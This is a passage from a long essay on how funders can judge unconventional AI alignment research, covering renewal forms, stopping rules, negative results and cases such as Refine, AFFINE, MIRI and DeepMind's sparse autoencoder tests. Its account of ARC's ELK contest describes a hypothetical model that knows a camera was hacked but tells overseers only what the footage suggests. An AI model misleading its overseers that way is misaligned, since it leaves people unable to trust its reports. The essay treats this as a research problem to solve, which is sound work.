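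Funders can use part of Dai's argument even if leaders would not wait. Dai considers making an obscure problem widely understood almost as good as solving it. A researcher who has done that can show results at renewal, because the funder can ask other people whether they now understand the problem and have changed their plans.

### What papers are good for

A funder that stops asking for papers has to provide their benefits in some other way. The most important benefit is that strangers can find the mistakes in a paper, whereas a theorist working alone can go on refining a bad idea for years. One reply to Wentworth quoted the AI safety advocate Conor Leahy as saying that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality.

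Defenders of slow work often mention Darwin and Einstein, who went years without publishable results on their main questions. But both men had critics to write to. One commenter noted that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters in his lifetime and Einstein more than 14,500, though some of these were personal.

Papers also protect against favoritism. Anyone can read a stranger's paper, but private notes and promising conversations mostly help people who already know a grantmaker. Richard Möhn, who tried to enter the field from southern Japan and had few contacts to vouch for him, would probably have done even worse in a system based on personal impressions. Habryka warns donors about grifters and confidence games, and such schemes are easier to run when nobody expects a public result.

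A researcher whose grant ends will need something to show an employer. A funder could therefore ask for one public piece of writing a year that critics could challenge, such as a long post, a proof or a report on failed experiments. The funder should not require conference acceptance, and should judge the piece by what the researcher learned from the replies.

### What past grants to unproven people show

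In an online discussion about early-career grants, a skeptic saw the grants' disappointing record as slight evidence against them, and thought more opportunists were applying now that the grants were better known. Someone replied that most of the grants had been too short, and had demanded too much output, to be a proper test.

Suppose a funder of unconventional alignment research thinks each grant has either a 2% or a 0.2% chance of producing a breakthrough, and considers the two rates equally likely. If it makes 50 grants and none produces a breakthrough, its confidence in the 2% rate should fall from 50% to 29%, because that outcome has a 36% chance at the 2% rate and a 90% chance at the 0.2% rate.

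If the grants were so short that only a quarter of the eventual breakthroughs could have appeared, the same 50 failures should lower the funder's confidence only to 44%. All of these figures are illustrative. They support the skeptic's view that past results count for something, but also the reply that short grants provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Neither side had data on how many people received these grants or what they did afterward.

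The two sides ended up fairly close. Both wanted strict selection, but the defender of longer grants wanted to choose people for how they think rather than for what they have finished.

### Judging how someone's thinking develops

The defender proposed accepting people after at least a year of light mentorship, based on how their thinking developed. For example, the researcher could write two pages each month about what they now believe and what changed their mind. A mentor would read the notes and talk to the researcher for an hour. At the end of the year, the mentor and a second reader, who has seen all the notes but never met the researcher, would each write a recommendation.

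If reading and replying takes another hour a month, the mentor spends 24 hours a year on each person, or three working weeks for five people. The researcher also needs money to live on in the meantime. A funder could use the six-month paid trial described earlier as the first half of the year, or base its decision on six sets of notes and accept a less reliable judgment.

Both readers should look for signs that the researcher keeps asking why a question seems central, what anyone could do with the answer, and whether there is a way around the problem. The skeptic in the discussion wanted newcomers to study earlier work on agent foundations first, having wasted time on new ideas before understanding the main constraints. The defender replied that most people who study that work miss its deeper lessons, so one can learn more about them from the questions they ask than from what they have read.

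The defender also wanted funders to value good critiques as highly as new proposals. When a field has many possible approaches and little progress on any of them, an argument that rules out half of them may be worth more than another proposal. A funder could accept such an argument as a grantee's main result and pay a supporter of a criticized approach to reply.

A critique can also be premature. One reader thought Wentworth was far too confident that Alice's problem and Bob's method were dead ends, and warned against giving up at the first apparent hurdle. The funder should ask the critic what evidence would show the critique is wrong.

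### Two programs for unusual framings

In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, explained a $25,000 donation to PIBBSS. Unlike MATS, PIBBSS recruits experienced academics from other disciplines and helps them develop new approaches to AI safety. MATS selects people who suit its established mentors, but Kidd wanted someone to support "Connectors," researchers who link speculative theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of work. In Kidd's view, Connectors need 12 to 24 months to develop and few employers want them, but the few who succeed can have an outsized influence on the field.

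Kidd admitted that he didn't know how to evaluate such research and relied on the judgment of the people running PIBBSS. His main reservation was that PIBBSS might be moving toward mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which could make it easier to fund. He also wanted PIBBSS to publish its selection process so others could criticize it.

Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS who had recently stepped down as its leader, replied that the research from its first two years had been somewhat disappointing. Ammann had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because their authors had no way to test them. PIBBSS therefore began to look for ambitious theory that could eventually make predictions about real systems. Ammann wanted it to develop ideas from their earliest stage until they had some legible evidence behind them and could attract support elsewhere.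 A funder could likewise expect evidence that outsiders can judge when a researcher moves on to a larger funder, rather than at the first application.

Adam Scholl asked whether PIBBSS would have accepted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, who did not seem to depend on quick feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, then its research director, thought it would. Teixeira preferred early experiments, but he did not want staff preferences to decide everything. He left final decisions about the summer fellowship to mentors, after a process that involved a selection committee.

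AFFINE, a month-long seminar in 2026, went further and tried to remove the pressure for output. Its 30 participants were there to look for better ways of framing the alignment problem, not to write papers. The organizers argued that skill at framing problems will matter more as AI gets better at well-specified research, because people will still have to find the right questions.

At first AFFINE's participants did not believe that nobody would judge their output, and they tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. The team at Bank of America that avoided failures had reacted similarly. AFFINE's organizers solved the problem by telling participants directly that the goal was ambitious theory, with no experiments and nothing anyone could expect to make real headway on in a month. Participants taught one another, using an app on which they listed the topics they could explain. The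 organizers concluded that they should have scheduled fewer activities and left more time for talking at whiteboards.

A month later, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10. They had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the organizers put little weight on the scores. The seminar is better evidence about how people react to a promise than about whether the promise improves research. If participants doubted such a promise with only a month at stake, a grantee whose income depends on renewal will probably doubt it more.

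### Choosing the judges

The defender of two-year grants also wanted experienced alignment researchers to have more say and grantmakers less. Each established researcher might get five tokens, each of which would fund one person for two years with no further questions. At $60,000 a year, a token would cost $120,000. Giving ten researchers five tokens each would cost $6 million, and giving them one each would cost $1.2 million.

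Tokens allow one person's enthusiasm to outweigh other people's doubts, which an average score does not. Consider two proposals with illustrative scores out of 10:

| Proposal | Five reviewers' scores | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of a known method | 7, 7, 6, 7, 6 | 6.6 | 7 |
| Unconventional framing | 10, 9, 4, 3, 4 | 6.0 | 10 |

A panel that ranks by average picks the first, while one that looks for a champion picks the second. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore suggest relying more on champions and choosing some reviewers who have taken risks in their own work. They also cite evidence that reviewers lower their scores after hearing criticism more than they raise them after praise. Reviewers should therefore write down their scores before they talk to each other.

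Experts favor some approaches over others, though. One commenter on Wentworth's essay proposed funding whatever forecasters expect to be liked in five years by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered agent foundations. That would make funding depend on a single school of thought's views. Another commenter, who was grateful for MIRI's past support, thought the institute had suffered from being something of an echo chamber.

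Lightcone Commons lets donors choose between evaluators who disagree. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and donors rank the evaluators they trust or choose projects directly. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor with $10 million wants a project to receive up to $100,000 in total, and a donor with $5 million wants it to receive up to $150,000. The first donor would pay about $67,000 of the first $100,000 and the second about $33,000. The second donor would then pay the remaining $50,000 alone.

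Nobody can veto a grant, so an unusual project needs to convince only one evaluator who has a donor's backing. Applicants describe their work, plans and team in whatever form they like, so they can argue for a project instead of listing papers. Habryka expected donors to give between $15 million and $25 million in the first round, with recommendations in October 2026 and a new round every three months. It will take years to find out whether the evaluators chose well.

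The fees may discourage evaluators from recommending unusual researchers. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, which is $2,400 for a two-year grant of $120,000 and $40,000 for a $2 million grant to an organization. Understanding an unknown theorist's work could easily take as long as assessing the organization. Evaluators are also paid only if donors follow their advice, so they have some reason to recommend people whose credentials donors will recognize.

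The platform also lets donors give selected people a budget for immediate grants. If a person with such a budget gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round goes back into that person's budget. This encourages people to fund projects that other evaluators will like. Habryka urges donors to enlarge the budgets of people whose grants prove highly valuable. That would help if donors wait long enough to find out.

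### A renewal form

The form below is for the review at month 22 of the sample grant. Reviewers read it alongside the researcher's dated notes and record a provisional decision before they see any list of publications.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| What did you believe when the grant began that you no longer believe? | A specific claim, and the argument or result that changed your mind |
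| What have you ruled out? | An approach that a sensible person might have tried, and the assumption that fails |
| What is the best objection to your agenda? | The objection in terms its author would accept, and your reply |
| Who has used your work or changed their plans because of it? | Someone we can contact; "nobody yet" is acceptable |
| What would you do next? | The next question, and what would persuade you to drop it |
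| Is there anything else you would like us to read? | Papers, posts, code or nothing |

"I learned a great deal about agency" is a poor answer to the first question. A better one might be: "I assumed that an agent's goals stay fixed when it copies itself. In March I found a case where they don't, so my main theorem covers far fewer systems than I had hoped." A reviewer can check the second answer, even though it describes a setback.

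Grantees will learn what reviewers like, just as they now learn what conferences like. Some signs that they are writing for the form:

- They rule out ideas that nobody took seriously. The notes from the start of the grant should show that the researcher, or someone else, once expected the idea to work.
- Their failures are always minor. If every variation fails but the main assumption never comes into question, they may have avoided testing it.
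- They change their minds only in the direction of the reviewer's known opinions, usually just after a meeting.
- They wrote most of the notes in the last few weeks. File histories can reveal this.
- They criticize only rival agendas and never their own.
- They cannot explain their own notes. AI can produce two years of plausible notes in an afternoon, so the reviewer should pick an old entry at random and ask about it in a call.

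None of these proves bad faith, since people also tidy their notes before a deadline or come to agree with a reviewer who is right. The reviewer should ask for an explanation before counting them against anyone.

The funder should also check its own renewal decisions. If it renews 80% of grantees with conference papers and 30% of those without, reviewers may still be rewarding papers, and applicants will notice. It should also compare renewal rates between grantees whom a reviewer knew before the first grant and those whom no reviewer knew. In a group of 20, differences like these can arise by chance, so a small fund would need to combine several years of decisions or pool its records with other funds.

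## Telling a well-run failure from poor work

Reviewers who stop counting papers still have to judge researchers whose agendas failed. If an agenda was unlikely to succeed from the start, its failure alone is very weak evidence about the researcher, so reviewers have to look at how the researcher worked.

### How little one failure shows

Suppose strong researchers succeed at a long shot 12% of the time and weak ones 4%. A funder backs 100 of each without knowing who is who. On average, 12 strong researchers and 4 weak ones succeed. Of the 184 who fail, 88 are strong, so a failure lowers the chance that a researcher is strong only from 50% to about 48%.

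Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer. It is easiest to use with odds. A 50% chance of being strong means odds of 1 to 1. To update them, multiply by the chance that a strong researcher would fail, divided by the chance that a weak one would:

odds after one failure = 1 × 0.88 / 0.96 = 0.92

Odds of 0.92 to 1 are a probability of 0.92/1.92, or 48%. Each further failure on an unrelated long shot multiplies the odds by 0.92. Five failures bring the probability down to 39%, and reaching 20% would take 16 failures, or 48 years of work at three years per agenda.

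On a safe project, where strong researchers succeed 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, a single failure is enough to reach 20%.

| | Long shot | Safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Strong researchers who succeed | 12% | 90% |
| Weak researchers who succeed | 4% | 60% |
| Chance of being strong after one failure | 48% | 20% |
| Chance of being strong after one success | 75% | 60% |

Most people learn to judge colleagues on ordinary work, where failure is a sign of poor work. A reviewer who judges long shots the same way will drop people on almost no evidence.

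Start-up founders show a similar pattern. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, estimated that venture-backed founders whose previous company had gone public had a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with 22% for founders who had failed and 21% for first-time founders. The 22% somewhat overstates the prospects of founders who fail, because it covers only those who persuaded a venture investor to back them again. Reputation may also explain part of the advantage after a success, since customers and suppliers prefer to deal with someone who has succeeded before.

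A reviewer should ask how other people fared at similar work. In the same data, 52% of the computer start-ups founded in 1983 eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues think choosing a good year is partly a skill, but failure was still much more common among the 1985 start-ups. If everyone who tried a particular alignment framing got stuck, one more failure is mostly evidence about the framing.

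How someone worked can be much better evidence of their ability than whether their long shot succeeded. Suppose 80% of strong researchers run a test that could settle their question, but only 30% of weak ones do. A researcher whose long shot fails then has a 71% chance of being strong if they ran such a test and a 21% chance if they didn't, assuming that running the test does not change the odds of success. Nobody has measured these rates in alignment, but the outcome of a long shot would be the better guide only if the two rates were nearly equal.

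### What to write down before starting

A well-run negative result shows that an approach does not work, using a test that could have shown it working, and is reported so that others can use it. Reviewers will struggle to recognize one if nobody recorded what the approach was meant to achieve, so the researcher should write a one-page plan before starting. Scientists do much the same for a registered report, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results.

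Take a researcher who thinks that some quantity calculated from a neural network's weights can reveal that the network has learned a new goal before it acts on that goal. The plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The quantity rises before the network starts to pursue the new goal. |
| Test | A colleague trains 20 small networks and flips a coin for each to decide whether to give it a new goal. I say which ones have it, using only the weights. |
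| Stopping rule | I will drop the agenda if I have tested three versions of the quantity by month 12 and none has classified at least 15 of the 20 networks correctly. |
| Checkpoints | Month 3: the networks are ready. Months 6, 9 and 12: results for each version. |

The pass mark affects how informative a failure is. Someone who guesses has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, while a method that is right 85% of the time has a 93% chance, so a failure would be informative. If the researcher instead tested only five networks and required all five to be right, guessing would still succeed only about 3% of the time, but the good method would fail about 56% of the time (1 − 0.85^5).

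If the researcher initially thought there was a 10% chance that a version was that good, failure in the larger test should reduce that estimate to less than 1%, while failure in the smaller one should reduce it only to 6%. Other people can skip the version if it fails the larger test, but failure in the smaller test leaves the question almost as open as before.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is a condition, written down before the work starts, under which the researcher will drop the agenda. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, recommends combining "a state and a date" in *Mental Models to Help You Cut Your Losses*, an excerpt from her book *Quit* published in Behavioral Scientist. The example above has both. A rule such as "I will stop if there is no significant progress" gives no date and no specific state, and a researcher can nearly always find something significant in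 a year's work.

Duke also recommends doing the hardest part first. She takes the advice from Astro Teller, who runs X, Alphabet's subsidiary for ambitious technologies. Teller imagines someone trying to teach a monkey to juggle flaming torches on a pedestal. Building the pedestal feels like progress, but it is useless if nobody can train the monkey.

Starting with the hard part of an agenda can save a lot of time. Suppose the hard part has a 20% chance of success, the easy part has a 95% chance, and each takes six months. A researcher who stops after a failure will spend 7.2 months on average if they start with the hard part and 11.7 months if they start with the easy part. The overall chance of success is the same in either order.

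Some agendas have no hard part that anyone can test early. X dropped a proposal for a hyperloop, a high-speed transport system, because its staff would have had to build nearly all of it to learn whether it worked. Dropping such projects makes sense for a company with plenty of other ideas, but the same standard would rule out much theoretical alignment work. A funder who accepts a slow agenda could instead ask for an intermediate claim that must be true if the theory is right.

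Duke argues that people who commit themselves in advance are more likely to quit on time, though her evidence comes mostly from poker and business, and she admits that her own rules worked imperfectly. Controlled experiments are less encouraging about rules that people write for themselves. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives to decide whether to continue with failing new products and found a strong bias toward continuing. Neither better information nor having executives commit to their own decision rules at launch helped much.

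Having executives commit to a rule set for them worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still. Neither remedy removed the bias completely. The experiments concerned products, where bad results are probably easier to recognize than in alignment theory, so alignment researchers may find it even harder to stop.

An outsider who barely understands an unconventional framing could easily write a bad rule for it. A reasonable compromise is for the researcher to draft the rule and a reviewer to tighten it before work begins. A second person with no stake in the agenda then decides whether the researcher has met the condition.

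Researchers should still be paid after a stopping rule ends their agenda. Under the sample grant clauses, a researcher who stops in month 12 can spend the remaining year on something else. Without that protection, a stopping rule is another threat of termination, so the researcher has good reason to write one that will never apply.

Researchers who learn something that makes the original rule seem wrong should be able to change it, but only before they see the result it depends on, and with a dated note explaining why. A funder might also allow one extension if the researcher asks before the deadline and names a specific obstacle that more time would remove.

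### Four questions afterwards

When the agenda ends, the reviewer can compare the plan with the notes and ask:

1. Did the researcher run the test? A different test is fine if the notes show that the change came before the results. So is an argument that made the test unnecessary, such as a proof in month two that the claim is false.
2. Could the test have succeeded? The reviewer should look for a case in which the method ought to work. If the quantity cannot identify a new goal even in a network built to make it obvious, the code may simply contain a bug.
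3. Did the researcher stop on time? Stopping early counts in the researcher's favor if the evidence was already clear.
4. What can others now skip? "Weights do not reveal goals" claims far too much. "These three quantities do not reveal new goals in small networks" is narrower, but another researcher can rely on it.

A project with a poor answer to one question may still be good work. For example, a researcher may run an excellent test three months late. But someone who never ran a test and cannot say what prevented it has not shown that the idea failed.

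### When no experiment can settle the matter

Conceptual work is harder to judge because its claims often change as the researcher comes to understand them. A proof may fail because the idea is wrong, or because the researcher stated the theorem badly. Two experts can also read the same argument and disagree about whether it matters to alignment. A theorist can still leave behind results that someone else can check:

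| Result | What it should contain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated obstacle | The exact step the approach cannot get past, and the ways around it that the researcher tried | Give the step to a theorist who has not seen the work, and to a current AI model |
| Counterexample | A case that meets all the assumptions but in which the approach fails | Go through the assumptions one at a time, then ask a supporter of the approach to repair it |
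| Failed derivation | Every step that holds, the first one that does not, and whether the conclusion is false or merely unproved | Ask a mathematician to check the steps up to the gap, or use proof-checking software |
| Hidden assumption | The place where the theory takes for granted what it was meant to explain | Remove the assumption and see what the theory can still explain |

A stated obstacle is the weakest of these, because one person's failure to get around it doesn't prove that it can't be done. If an AI model gets past the obstacle in an afternoon, the agenda may be worth reopening.

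In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran a contest for methods of training an AI model to answer questions honestly when it has information that its overseers lack. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants could win at least $5,000 without solving this problem if their method survived every counterexample ARC had already listed, so that ARC would need a new one to defeat it. A counterexample had to be a concrete description of a possible situation in which the method would fail.

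In one of ARC's illustrations, a camera watches a diamond, and a thief could hack the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. A model might know about the theft but report only what a person watching the footage would believe. Some entrants suggested rewarding answers that vary with what the model knows beyond the footage. The counterexample is a model that uses its internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage. Its answers vary, but they are no more honest. Another researcher can check this counterexample without sharing ARC's view of alignment.

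ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 across 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions. It grouped about 90% of the submissions by the counterexamples that defeated them. Many entrants had independently arrived at approaches ARC had already considered, so a good list of failed approaches could have saved them time.

Even with these rules, judging was difficult. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy decisions and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. Some counterexamples also relied on extra pessimistic assumptions about the world. ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, but a far-fetched counterexample need not refute a claim that a method usually works. The plan should therefore state whether the researcher claims that the method works in the worst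 case or only that it usually works.

### The Refine incubator

Refine was a 2022 program that tried to produce new framings of the alignment problem directly. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, hosted it, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it. Adam Shimi, who ran it, thought that training under established researchers taught newcomers to see the problem as their mentors did. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), published shortly before the program began, describes the plan.

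Five participants received a stipend, travel and housing for three months. They spent two weeks on the history of science and ways of thinking about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas and revising them after criticism. If an idea had no clear way forward, participants were to write something about it before moving on. Five established researchers, including Steven Byrnes and John Wentworth, agreed in advance to evaluate some of the output. Shimi planned to judge participants during selection and after the program but not during it, because he thought constant evaluation was corrosive.

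Refine aimed to create researchers with their own radically different agendas. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but not ones radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

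The participants had also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. They all said they would highly recommend the program, and several alignment researchers thought the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem. Shimi was pleased with this but still considered the pilot a failure by its original measure.

He blamed the recruitment first. Refine had advertised mainly on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes and cope with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research. He thought the program should have introduced participants much sooner to existing work and to the weaknesses in their models of alignment.

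Shimi decided against a second cohort partly because a better version would take more effort and MATS was already training conceptual researchers and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. He had also come to doubt the aim of creating new researchers. He argued that this leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment, and he thought his own team at Conjecture could work on that question directly.

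In a later online discussion, one commenter considered Refine more of a success than Shimi did. The commenter thought it harsh to count only genuinely new directions, which would be rare even in a program that did everything right, and expected variations on existing approaches to be the most common kind of success. The commenter agreed that three months was clearly too short, but warned that a longer program would have to be better for participants than what they would otherwise do. Someone else suggested asking established researchers whether participants were well on the way to promising new directions.

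The arithmetic supports the commenter. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time. With a 2% chance, all five would fail 90% of the time. A funder who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a 40% chance, which is only a small reason to abandon the idea. The result is strong evidence against a 50% success rate, at which all five would fail only 3% of the time.

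By the four questions, Refine was a fairly well-run failure. Shimi stated the aim beforehand, judged the program by that aim and explained what he would change, although the plan had no numerical threshold for success. Other organizers can learn from the recruitment mistake, but the test was too small and short to show whether incubators for new framings can work.

Longer follow-up might also change the verdict. AFFINE listed Linda Linsefors, one of Refine's five participants, among the mentors for its 2026 seminar. This is only slight evidence in Refine's favor, because some participants had worked in alignment before they joined.

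AFFINE's seminar has a different weakness as a test. Its organizers would have liked to judge it by how freely participants could think, but AFFINE concedes it cannot measure this. They could still count the new agendas participants are pursuing two or three years later.

A longer program may give them the chance. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January and wants to start a longer fellowship. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* described an earlier version of the fellowship, a year-long program with grants for about ten promising people. Ten people over a year would be a better test than five over three months, especially if the organizers wrote down their criteria for success beforehand.

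### Two ways to misjudge a failure

A funder that expects most grants to fail can end up excusing people who did little work, or who never meant to do it. They can describe the result as a brave attempt, and the funder has no success rate to hold against them. Some warning signs:

- The final report describes the ambition of the idea at length and the test in one sentence.
- The obstacle that ended the work was already well known when it began.
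- The explanation for the failure would have fitted any result.
- The researcher spent most of the grant on a website, a reading list or software, and hardly touched the hard question.
- The same person has raised money for the same promise before, under another name, and cannot say what has changed.

Honest researchers will show some of these signs too. Suppose 20 agendas fail and two of the researchers were idle. If a sign appears in 80% of idle cases and 20% of honest ones, a person who shows it has only a 31% chance of having been idle. A funder who cut off everyone with that sign would punish more than two honest people for each idle one. A second, independent sign with the same rates raises the chance to 64%. One sign is therefore a reason to read the notes and talk to the researcher, while several that remain unexplained after that are a good reason not to renew.

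The opposite mistake is to let a hardworking researcher continue for years because nobody can say whether the agenda has failed. This usually starts with vague words such as "promising" in the stopping rule. The checkpoints then move each time the researcher misses one, and results that would once have counted as failures become "useful lessons" for the next version. Regular feedback, which Manso's model also requires, makes this easier to notice.

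A researcher who answers every counterexample by adding an assumption is harder to judge. Mathematicians do this all the time, and the narrower theorem may be valuable. The reviewer could ask whether anyone would have funded the agenda if it had proposed the narrower claim from the start. Probably no one would have funded, for example, a theory of how AI systems form goals that applies only to systems that never learn anything new.

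A clear stopping rule will sometimes end an agenda that was right. As Leo Gao pointed out, experts dismissed neural networks for years before they worked well. The researcher can reduce this risk by adding a condition for reopening the agenda, such as cheaper computing, proof of a missing theorem or access to larger models. In the example with 20 small networks, the researcher might recommend in the final note trying again if someone finds another way to locate goals in a network's weights, because the researcher would then know where to look.

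## Publishing negative results and giving credit for them

A report on a failed research agenda helps other researchers only if they can find it, and many people who abandon an idea never publish one. The author spends weeks on work that mostly benefits readers and may look weak beside someone else's success.

Suppose six groups will have the same idea over the next few years, and each will need six months to learn that it does not work. The first group could spend a month writing up its failure. If half of the other five find the report and believe it, the report saves 15 months of work. At $5,000 a month, the report costs $5,000 and saves $75,000, but the author gets none of that money. Even if only one other group might try the idea, writing the report saves time on average if it has more than a one-in-six chance of stopping that group.

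Authors also doubt that anyone will value the result. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a researcher who found that the inventors of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. The researcher thought the field would not value a publication about this and never documented the finding outside Twitter.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

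A language model turns text into long lists of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers hope that each pattern matches one concept a person can understand.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had put much of their own effort into this method, reported a test of its practical value. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with ambitious tasks, such as detecting deception, they should already do something useful that simpler methods could not. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a basic classifier that works directly on the original numbers, at recognizing prompts from users who wanted to cause harm. Some of these prompts were disguised with jailbreaks (wording that gets around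 a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single pattern from the autoencoder could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 patterns could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. The patterns helped the team notice misleading formatting differences in its data, though fixing those may also have helped the linear probes.

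The team then cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders and turned to other topics, such as models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. Smith and colleagues did not think the method was useless. They wrote that this test alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had found similar problems.

The researchers thought the results were a poor fit for a paper and published them as an informal post. LessWrong curated the post (recommended it to readers), partly because it reported negative results. In the comments, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the linear probes, so the test showed less about the method than it seemed to. Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, replied that harmful intent was a task people cared about and that such a large gap was a bad sign. The results would not have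 received this criticism if they had stayed in a private document.

Another participant in the discussion with Marks recalled finding, during a 2023 MATS program, that some very simple methods worked well for locating concepts inside a model. The results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and the participant thought a separate paper might have drawn more attention to them.

A similar negative result did become a full paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), whose co-authors included Rajamanoharan and Nanda, showed that simple methods could match several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admit that promising results misled them at first. The autoencoders' advantage disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong simpler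 method.

Work on the method continued, with harder tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports tests of four leading designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew in advance. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

### MIRI's 2017 research program

MIRI, the institute that pioneered agent foundations, admitted to a larger failure but published much less about it. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for building alignable AI without the kind of machine learning behind today's models. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed." Neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

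Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Some staff left for other work, some tried to rescue the research and others moved on to new experiments. The announcement covered only the program begun in 2017, and MIRI continued its older work on agent foundations.

MIRI kept most of its research private by default, so outsiders learned that two experienced people had lost hope, but not which step had failed. Someone with the same idea in 2021 would not have known what to avoid. Secrecy can make sense if the details would help people build more dangerous AI, but a funder could still ask for a private report and show it to the few researchers most likely to repeat the work.

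MIRI had already received about $6.4 million that year and did not hold a formal winter fundraiser. Because the money came before the announcement, it does not show that donors forgave the failure, but it meant MIRI could admit the failure and still cover its expenses. When MIRI later turned toward policy and public outreach, commenters on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* praised its humility. One found the decision especially impressive because MIRI was among the oldest and most prestigious alignment organizations.

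### Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research was a start-up that tried to automate AI safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment, and its system would write the code, run it and report the results. The founder had left a machine-learning job after a MATS program in 2024, raised $125,000 and parted with two co-founders.

In early 2026 the founder spent about a month and $30,000 worth of computing on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and raised the system's average score from 0.547 to 1.624. But a friend who tried the app could not work out how to use it. The founder was burned out by then and decided to stop unless someone paid for the work. Coefficient Giving turned down a proposed $1 million budget, citing too little research experience, and the founder took contract work.

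The founder wrote in the postmortem that waiting through six-month grant cycles had cost about $5,000 a month in savings. The founder had come to suspect that a grant too small for the work can do more harm than good, because the recipient keeps trying but can't finish. The founder also regretted not producing the benchmark results six to ten months earlier, when they might have impressed funders. By the time of the postmortem, newer models already matched or beat those results.

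Other founders can learn a lot from this account, but it is weak evidence about whether automating safety research is a good idea, because the project had other problems. It combined a new app, a research system and a new organization, with too few people for any of them, and AI companies were building similar tools faster.

### Who can afford to publish a failure

These cases suggest that secure or well-known authors find it easier to publish failures. The DeepMind researchers had jobs and could move to another topic. MIRI had money and a reputation. Coordinal's founder had neither, and the postmortem drew no comments, at least at first. Three cases are weak evidence, though, particularly since nobody can count the people who never published their failures. Some independent researchers do publish accounts of their failures, as Richard Möhn did after leaving alignment.

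Readers also have a good reason to treat unknown authors differently. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working. If it works, a careful researcher will find that out 90% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time.

| Readers' initial confidence that the author is careful | Chance that the idea works, after a reported failure | Chance that the author is careless, after a reported failure |
|---|---|---|
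| 95% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 29% | 61% |

Readers learn less about an idea when the author reporting a negative result is unknown, and they think worse of that author. Schaeffer and colleagues write from experience that junior researchers who cannot reproduce a famous laboratory's results may similarly face unfair criticism and start to doubt themselves.

An unknown author can reduce this penalty by publishing the code and showing that the test detects success in an easy case. A funder who has read the author's notes can help by saying publicly that the work was careful.

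### Registered reports

A registered report removes the risk that a journal will reject a study because its result was disappointing. The researcher submits the question, method and planned analysis before collecting data, when reviewers can still ask for changes. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided that the researcher follows the plan and explains any departures from it.

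The best-known measurement of the effect comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis held up in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of that gap is probably due to the choice of topic, because many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies that the researchers may have doubted. But psychologists' hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96% of the time.

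The format suits an alignment experiment with a fixed test, such as classifying 20 small networks, but it suits theory badly because a theorist often discovers the real question along the way. Review of the plan can also take months, which is too long for a researcher on a six-month grant. To speed this up, a funder could approve the one-page plan directly and promise to count the final report as a full result, whatever it shows.

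### Conferences and workshops

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, now includes "Negative Results" among the contribution types that authors choose from when submitting to its main program (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret the criteria differently for each. Another type is for highly novel ideas that a single paper cannot fully test, and it might suit an unconventional framing.

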